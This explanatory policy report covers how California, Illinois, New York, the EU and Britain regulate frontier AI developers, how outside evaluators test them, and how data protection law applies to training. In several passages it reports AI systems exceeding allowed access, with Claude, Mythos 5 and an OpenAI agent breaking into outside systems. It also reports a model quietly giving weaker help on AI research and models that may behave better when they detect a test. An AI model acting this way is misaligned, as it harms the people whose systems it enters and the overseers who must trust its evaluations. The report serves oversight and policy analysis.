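An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has missed a deadline or failed to follow its safety framework. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report such problems, or using contracts to silence them. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

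The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing engineer who noticed the hospital break-in in the logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations.

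Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except any the report accuses.

California law helps employees who sue over retaliation. Once an employee proves that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a much higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires showing only that a claim is more likely true than not. Employees who win can also recover legal fees.

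Illinois has nearly the same rules on contracts, retaliation and internal channels, but its act omits these advantages in court. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff must rely on general employment law. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found whistleblower protections in all except the RAISE Act and the voluntary Seoul commitments.

### California's first year

Nobody outside government can yet say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal that Cal OES has opened for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but gives no figures. Members of the public can also file reports. CalMatters (2025) explained after the law passed that the state won't release incident reports in response to public records requests. The state can share them with legislators and the governor,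 possibly with redactions.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. These will be the first official figures, but a low number will be hard to interpret. It could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to notice incidents, or that the definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong.

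There is no official count of frameworks either. Companies publish them on their own websites, and California, unlike New York and Illinois, doesn't keep a public list of the developers it covers. A count would show little about the law's effect, since the legislature noted at passage that the major developers already published such documents. It would be more useful to compare the promises developers made before and after the law made them enforceable.

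As of early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public. This is weak evidence about whether companies are complying, because the law is in its first year and the attorney general can hardly detect a broken promise about internal testing without a tip from inside the company.

The most detailed assessment so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step but finds that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It leaves open, among other choices, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Its contributors know the law well, but not all of them are disinterested. One now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, which must comply with the law.

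### Disclosure first, or standards first

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue, as AEI does, that prescriptive rules would soon be out of date. A 2024 rule requiring particular tests, for example, might have missed the risks of agents that work for hours without supervision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the disclosure-first approach "trust but verify". *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

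Disclosure also makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to drop a safety promise quietly, even if nobody learns anything about AI from what it publishes. SB 53 lets the company drop the promise, but it must publish the change and a reason, which journalists, customers and its own staff can then challenge.

Critics object that developers are still setting their own standards. The campaign group ARI acknowledges in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their commitments, but points out that it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

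Fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks gives them an incentive to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to check its agents' logs every day, while a rival promises to check them "as appropriate". Both take 40 days to discover a break-in. California can fine the first company for breaking its framework, but it would struggle to show that the second had broken its own.

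The fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $600 million. Reputation may matter more to these companies than either fine, especially if they sell to hospitals and banks, but that depends on outsiders finding out about the violation.

These objections are stronger against treating disclosure as sufficient than against requiring it first, since a regulator writing binding standards would need much of the same information. The more serious problem is that SB 53 doesn't collect enough of that information. Near misses are the most useful evidence about rare disasters because they are more common and can happen without anyone getting hurt, yet the law's definition of an incident excludes most of them. Removing the injury requirement, as the FRONTIER Act would, seems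 an easy improvement and wouldn't commit California to any view about how developers should build their models.

Verification is harder to add, because somebody has to look inside the company. Of the three states, only Illinois requires this, with a yearly independent audit from 2028.

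## Government testing and independent audits

Most outside checks on frontier models happen because the developer agreed to them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models by invitation, and since autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work in their offices. What these evaluators can find depends heavily on what the developer shows them.

### What an outsider can see

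Suppose a developer claims that its agent won't break into other people's computers, and that staff would notice if it tried.

A tester with an ordinary account can give the agent hacking tasks and see whether it refuses. This checks the product as customers get it, but a refusal doesn't show what the model could do if somebody got around its safeguards. The tester also may not be seeing the model's full capability. For example, Anthropic had set its Fable and Mythos models to recognise requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026).

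Testing a version without safeguards gives evaluators a much better idea of what the model can do. They may also get the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The chain of thought can help show why the model did something, and checkpoints can help show when the behaviour first appeared.

A company could do well on every test of its model and still leave its monitoring logs unread for weeks, so these tests don't show whether staff would notice a break-in. To check that, an evaluator needs to see the logs and incident records and talk to the engineers who run the monitors.

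### Testing by governments

Britain's AISI tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology, chemistry and hacking, and tries to defeat their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both rely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. They give their findings to the developer but can't require changes. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

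Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

Neither institute appears to have published its testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell what a developer may redact or how long it may delay a result. AISI does publish some embarrassing findings. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own cybersecurity testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

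### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest arrangement so far is Anthropic's with METR. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Six METR staff therefore have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the scheme to bank supervisors stationing examiners inside large banks.

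METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can redact information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

In September, Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, but the programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more restrictive. Its four assessors each have their own subject. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is checking the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and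 debug training.

| Arrangement | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Some models before release, by agreement | Terms apparently unpublished; both have published some results |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access much like an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions, on which METR can comment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and pre-approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
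| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model | OpenAI can request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

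OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers.

The limits on publishing matter more. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, restrict it in a different way. If an employee tells Apollo's staff that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI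 declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Several safety researchers think OpenAI has broken its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027. It will also publish the requests for further access that OpenAI refused, which should make any narrowing of the work easier to see.

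### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims several times before METR staff began working inside the company. The October 2026 review is an example of what an outside reviewer can do with documents alone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The company reasoned that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from the remaining kinds of misalignment.

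In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

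That last finding is a good argument for outside review, because no reader of the public version could have reached it. The review could also test whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but it could not establish that the evidence was complete, since Anthropic supplied all of it. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the conclusion becomes less reassuring with each stronger model.

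Anthropic had the right to veto this review. It made no redactions, and after its feedback Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor wording changes, clarifications and some changes to methodology. Still, a right to veto makes a set of published reviews hard to interpret, because readers can't know whether a harsher one was vetoed. The October terms for METR's embedded staff removed that problem.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public sign that the models had automated a key field, supported the conclusion.

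Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A second opinion is especially useful on this question because a company has an interest in deciding that it hasn't crossed its own threshold.

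### Making the checks compulsory

All of these arrangements depend on the developer's continued consent. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and California's SB 1047 would have required them from 2026. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

The EU has stronger formal powers. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. The voluntary Code of Practice also calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but exempts a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

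In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would make outside checks compulsory, unlike the audits promised under the White House accord.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their firms, and can fine or expel them. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. The members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

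A body like this could hire specialists at industry salaries and revise its tests much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But it would need a law behind it. FINRA's penalties work because a firm that leaves can't carry on its business, while an AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep operating. FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm dominates it, but a frontier AI body might have six, including Google.

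FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his enormous fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business outside their remit. An AI standards body that examined only released models would similarly miss problems in unreleased ones.

### Paying the evaluator

Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, which it chose in September to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better, but no such fund exists yet.

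There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with factories that had to hire their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A similar system seems feasible for AI, since developers could pay into a fund and a public authority could choose the auditor.

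Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because auditors such as Transluce and METR still need AI companies' permission to do their work. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in print counts against the harshest version of this criticism, but a law should not have to rely on the character of one non-profit.

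### Too few evaluators and too many logs

METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, partners with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR is wrong about how to test models, several apparently separate checks could share the mistake.

The amount of material is also far beyond what people can read. After incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Six people reading one a minute, for 1,800 hours a year each, would need about 14 years:

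9,200,000 ÷ 60 ÷ (6 × 1,800) ≈ 14.2

Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Outside auditors will have to do something similar and would be wise to use a different company's model.

Even so, the prospect of outside review can help before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic had reported three break-ins in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth, from January, only while gathering more transcripts to give to METR.

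### Security during testing

Every outsider with access gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR, 2026). Having outsiders work on the developer's own premises and laptops reduces this risk because the weights never have to leave the company.

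Accidents during testing have done more visible damage. All four Claude break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Compulsory testing would mean more tests of models without safeguards, so it should come with rules for isolating those models.

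### Behaviour that tests miss

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its risk report. Adding test questions won't help much if the model can recognise them all.

Evaluators can try to get around this by reading the model's raw reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable at all. Apollo will also look for subversion while OpenAI uses its models internally for ordinary work, when a model has less reason to think that anyone is testing it.

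Records of real use can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare break-in of June 2026. An auditor who had access to the logs and a reason to check them in July might have found it before OpenAI did.

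## Which government can bind a developer

An auditor can insist on reading a developer's logs only if some government has power over that developer. After the Medicare break-in, Australian officials couldn't enter the company's offices in San Francisco and demand the records. Most countries would be in the same position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

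### Three ways to reach a developer

A government has the most power over a company based in its own territory. It can search the company's offices, question staff, seize money and prosecute executives. It can also regulate a model that the company never sells. The US government relied on this kind of power in June 2026, when its export controls led to Mythos and Fable being removed from public access.

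Britain has a little of this power too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. But DeepMind belongs to a Californian parent company, and all three could move sensitive work abroad if British rules became too burdensome.

A government can also regulate whatever people sell or use in its territory, wherever the seller is based. Japanese car makers meet European crash standards so they can sell cars in Europe. This power depends on how much the seller wants to stay in the market, and it usually applies only once a product arrives there, so it is a poor way to control training or internal deployment.

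The last way to bind a developer is through a regulated service, such as a hospital or a water company, because the state already supervises the service and can extend that supervision to the firms it depends on. In June 2024, attackers hit a company that ran pathology services for the National Health Service (NHS). According to *Summary of the Bill*, the government's factsheet on its cyber security bill, the attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals had security duties, but these did not prevent a weakness at one supplier from disrupting their work.

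Open-weight models are hard to regulate in any of these ways. If a Chinese company with no British office or income publishes a model's weights, a British fine would be almost impossible to collect.

### The EU's use of its market

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's broad reading, a developer can do this by offering the model for download, selling access to it over the internet or building it into a chatbot.

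Before placing a model on the EU market, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office. It must give up the role if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the AI Act. This gives officials a contact inside the EU, but they still rely on the threat of a fine or loss of access to the EU market to make the developer comply.

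The Act goes further for finished AI systems and covers some that nobody sells in the EU. Suppose a clinic in Lyon sends scans to an American firm, which runs them through its software in Ohio and sends back a report. The Act can apply to the firm because people use the output in the EU.

A developer can avoid the EU's duties on models by keeping its model out of the EU, but it has to exclude the EU clearly. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. This would be a serious burden for a small software company, which would have to document a model it didn't train, so such companies have good reason to check a model's licence before they build on it.

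Britain gets some of the benefit of EU regulation without passing its own law. If a developer tests a model more carefully to satisfy the EU, British customers usually get the same model. But the confidential safety documents and incident reports go to the AI Office in Brussels, and British officials have no right to see them.

### Britain's promised law

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the coming session of Parliament, but didn't list a bill for it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent body.

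The UK government has not introduced its AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The 2026 King's Speech did not include an AI bill.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, describes UK law on AI as "patchy and confused". The committee of MPs and peers found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. It wants whoever can best prevent a harm to be responsible for it. Heaton's *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (2026) reports that the committee also called for a risk-based AI law and a single independent regulator.

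Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

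On 12 October the minister, Narayan, went further, promising in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary" and telling developers not to release systems they couldn't adequately control. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) added that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. But the only legislation in the statement was a cyber security bill already before Parliament.

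### The amendment to the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious disruption. In health, the rules cover NHS trusts, the boards that plan local NHS services, and independent providers. They do not seem to cover ordinary care homes.

The bill would extend regulation to data centres and larger firms that run other organisations' IT. It would also let regulators designate "critical suppliers", partly in response to cases like the pathology attack. Regulated organisations would have to report harmful breaches that could have a significant impact, even if nothing had yet stopped working. They would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

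None of this was written for AI developers. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Narayan had mentioned that the regime might cover near misses and loss of control.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, reads it much more broadly. On this reading, the government could:

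- inspect AI companies anywhere in the world
- test their platforms
- require developers to test their own models
- impose sanctions on companies that refuse

The bill could reach a foreign developer through its critical supplier rules. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used a model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill's scope.

The two accounts are compatible, because a narrow purpose can come with wide powers. The detail will be in secondary legislation, which ministers make under an act and Parliament can normally accept or reject but not rewrite. The government plans to consult industry first. The amendment gives ministers powers, but it puts no new duty on any developer until they make those rules.

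Suppose an NHS trust uses a note-drafting tool that depends on an American company's model. The Department of Health and Social Care, which regulates healthcare under these rules in England, could designate the tool's maker if its failure would badly disrupt care. It is less clear whether the department could also designate the American developer. As introduced in 2025, the bill allowed regulators to designate only firms that supply a regulated organisation directly, and the developer supplies the tool's maker, not the trust. The amendment matters most if it lets regulators designate indirect suppliers like this one.

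Another power in the bill comes closer to a stop power. It would let the government direct a regulated organisation to take particular action in response to an imminent threat to national security. The government could presumably order the trust to disconnect the tool, which would work whether or not the developer cooperated. It might also be able to direct a developer that a regulator had designated.

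Even on the broadest reading, this law is about keeping essential services running. It would be poorly suited to regulating a model that helps someone grow a pathogen but is not supplied to any hospital or water company. It would also have done little about the Medicare break-in if that had happened in Britain, because OpenAI's agent attacked the portal from outside and OpenAI was not acting as the portal's supplier.

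Enforcement could also be messy, because twelve regulators share the regime. A developer whose model served hospitals, water companies and data centres in England might deal with the health department, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the communications regulator, Ofcom. None of them specialises in frontier AI.

The bill was still in the House of Lords in late October and does not appear to have become law by early December. Royal Assent, the last step in passing an act, would not bring most of it into force. According to the factsheet, which predates the AI amendment, the rules on critical suppliers, incident reporting and government directions need secondary legislation first.

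### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons business committee opened its inquiry in October by hearing from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. *Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November.

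The committee values AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. Nor does it ensure that a company will disclose an incident, or act if AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The report identifies ten gaps, and laws elsewhere already fill several of them at least partly:

| Gap in the UK | Closest existing rule elsewhere |
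|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | US states define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage, but set no acceptable level of risk |
| Legal powers to get access to models | The European Commission can demand access |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Controls on training, internal deployment and containment | Three US states require summaries of internal risk assessments |
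| Safety evidence before release | Three US states require a published report by the time of release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The EU and three US states |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The European Commission |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | The EU's open-source exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk |
| Liability and redress | Mostly ordinary law on negligence and products |
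| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois |

Britain could close some of these gaps much more easily than others. Parliament could protect whistleblowers in London offices, because they work in Britain. It could also require incident reports from any company selling to British customers. Controls on training are the hardest to impose, because most training happens abroad and may finish long before the company offers anything in Britain.

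The committee thinks Britain may need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Criminal penalties work well against a fraudster in Leeds but do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control in California. A convention could cover the Californian case, but only if the United States joined. The committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a convention in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

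The committee also wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. An explanation seems overdue, since the cyber security bill addresses AI through hospitals and power stations, while the committee's proposed duty would apply directly to developers.

### The risk of losing access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a new British AI law. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports his main reason: Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated. Reynolds thought that no country could pass such a law on its own. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, although the head of MI6, Britain's foreign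 intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is plainly right about the law, and the EU already does this for its own market. Reynolds's argument is about how the companies would respond.

A company will generally stay in a market if:

profit from the market > cost of complying + expected penalties

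Suppose a developer makes $500 million a year in Britain. It won't leave to avoid a reporting duty that costs $5 million, especially if it already files similar reports in California and the EU. But a rule that forced it to redesign its models for British customers alone could cost far more than the British market is worth. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so Britain is less able than the EU to make unusual demands.

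A rule requiring a test before release falls somewhere in between. A company's cheapest response may be to delay its British launch, losing a few months of sales there. British hospitals and businesses would then wait for tools that their American counterparts already had, including tools for finding security flaws.

A legal duty to test could make AISI's position worse. AISI now sees some models before they are released anywhere. A British law could easily require tests before a British release, but not before an American one. A company that resented the law might end its voluntary cooperation, release its model in the United States and only then submit it to AISI. According to Constantin, officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

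Some evidence suggests this access is fragile. Narayan's October statement describes weeks of talks with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" it.

But staying unregulated doesn't guarantee a country access to frontier models. Britain had no frontier AI law in June, when the American export controls cut off its users. And companies still release models in the EU, which has the strictest frontier rules in force. Smith, who opposes the British amendment, cites research in which developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases there, so most arrived on time.

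Reynolds's argument is therefore a good reason for Britain not to invent its own licensing system. It is much weaker against requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers or giving AISI a legal right to the documents that developers already send to Brussels, because none of these delays a release. Reynolds is probably right that Britain can't slow frontier AI development by itself, but most of the committee's proposals have more modest aims.

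### Federal and state law in the United States

American states face a version of Britain's problem, but Congress can also override their laws through preemption, a power it doesn't have over British law. Preemption could remove the only binding frontier AI laws in the United States.

States have wide power over what people sell within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. California has an even stronger claim over frontier AI, because many of the leading developers are based there. Trump's December 2025 executive order could not cancel state AI laws by itself. To defeat a state law in court, the federal government needs another legal ground, such as a conflict with existing federal law.

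Congress can write a preemption clause as a floor or a ceiling. Under a floor, states may add stricter rules. Federal health privacy law sets a floor, so a state can protect medical records more strongly than federal law does. A ceiling stops states from going further. Federal law on medical devices contains one, and in 2008 the Supreme Court relied on it to reject a lawsuit by a patient injured when a heart catheter burst. Because the FDA had approved the device, the patient could not use state law to argue that its design should have been safer.

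In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bills drafted in summer 2026 were narrower. The Great American AI Act, drafted in June by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have displaced state laws for three years, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act targeted state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

A three-year ceiling beginning on 1 January 2027 would have delayed New York's reporting duties until 2030 at the earliest, because the state's act takes effect that same day. Illinois would have lost the first two years of its audits. States would apparently have kept laws on other subjects, such as who must check an AI-drafted medical note or when a patient can sue a careless hospital.

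The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but its text was not public, so nobody outside the talks could tell exactly which laws or for how long.

Developers fairly complain that state rules are inconsistent. The same incident can have different deadlines in New York and California, and a fourth state could easily add another. These differences are manageable for now because a company can meet all three states' deadlines by working to the shortest. The more serious argument for federal law is that the federal government has intelligence agencies and controls exports, so it can judge and act on some national security risks that a state can't.

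That argument supports a strong federal law, but it doesn't justify removing state rules before Congress has passed one, when only the voluntary White House accord would remain. By early December, the drafts in Congress had moved toward keeping state rules. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would each set only minimum requirements, so if Congress chose a 15-day reporting deadline, New York could keep its 72-hour one.

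## How data protection law applies to building a model

Britain has no frontier AI law, but its data protection law, the UK GDPR, covers training runs that use personal data. The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Both apply to companies that use personal data, whatever their revenue or training compute. The United States has no federal equivalent.

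William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the ICO's remit runs from model training to the apps on people's phones. The ICO can't veto a new AI product. Companies have to consult it about some high-risk uses of data, but most of the law imposes duties on companies and gives individuals rights against them.

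### Personal data in the training set

The model in the earlier example has 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Much of its training text comes from web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. One of those pages is a 2014 post on a carers' forum, in which a woman writes under her own name about her father's dementia. She names him and his care home.

The post is personal data about both of them, even though anyone could already read it online, because a reader can identify them. If the father has since died, the GDPR no longer protects information about him, but the post still reveals things about his daughter. Deleting their names might not be enough, since the care home, the date and the family details could still identify them.

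The developer is the controller because it chooses to collect the text and decides what to do with it. A cloud company that only rents out the chips is usually a processor. If the developer downloads a ready-made copy of the web from another organisation, it still needs its own legal justification for training on that copy.

Whether the law applies to an American company that scrapes and trains entirely in the United States is less clear. The EU and UK versions of the GDPR both cover foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in their territory or monitor their behaviour. In October 2025 a British tribunal held that the UK GDPR could apply to Clearview AI, an American firm that scrapes photographs of faces for a search tool it sells to foreign police forces. A company training a general language model has a better argument that it isn't monitoring anybody, at least until it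 offers the model in Britain.

### The legitimate interests test on a forum post

A controller needs one of six lawful bases for using personal data. To rely on consent, a developer would have to ask millions of strangers, and the contract basis would cover only the developer's own customers. Another basis, legitimate interests, allows a controller to use personal data for its own purposes if it passes a three-step test. The ICO concluded in December 2024 that this was the only realistic basis for training generative AI on scraped text.

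The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how the test applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB was answering questions from the Irish authority, which supervises many of the large technology companies in Europe.

First, the developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but "advancing AI" is probably too vague. The EDPB expects some detail about the type of model and what it will do, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses.

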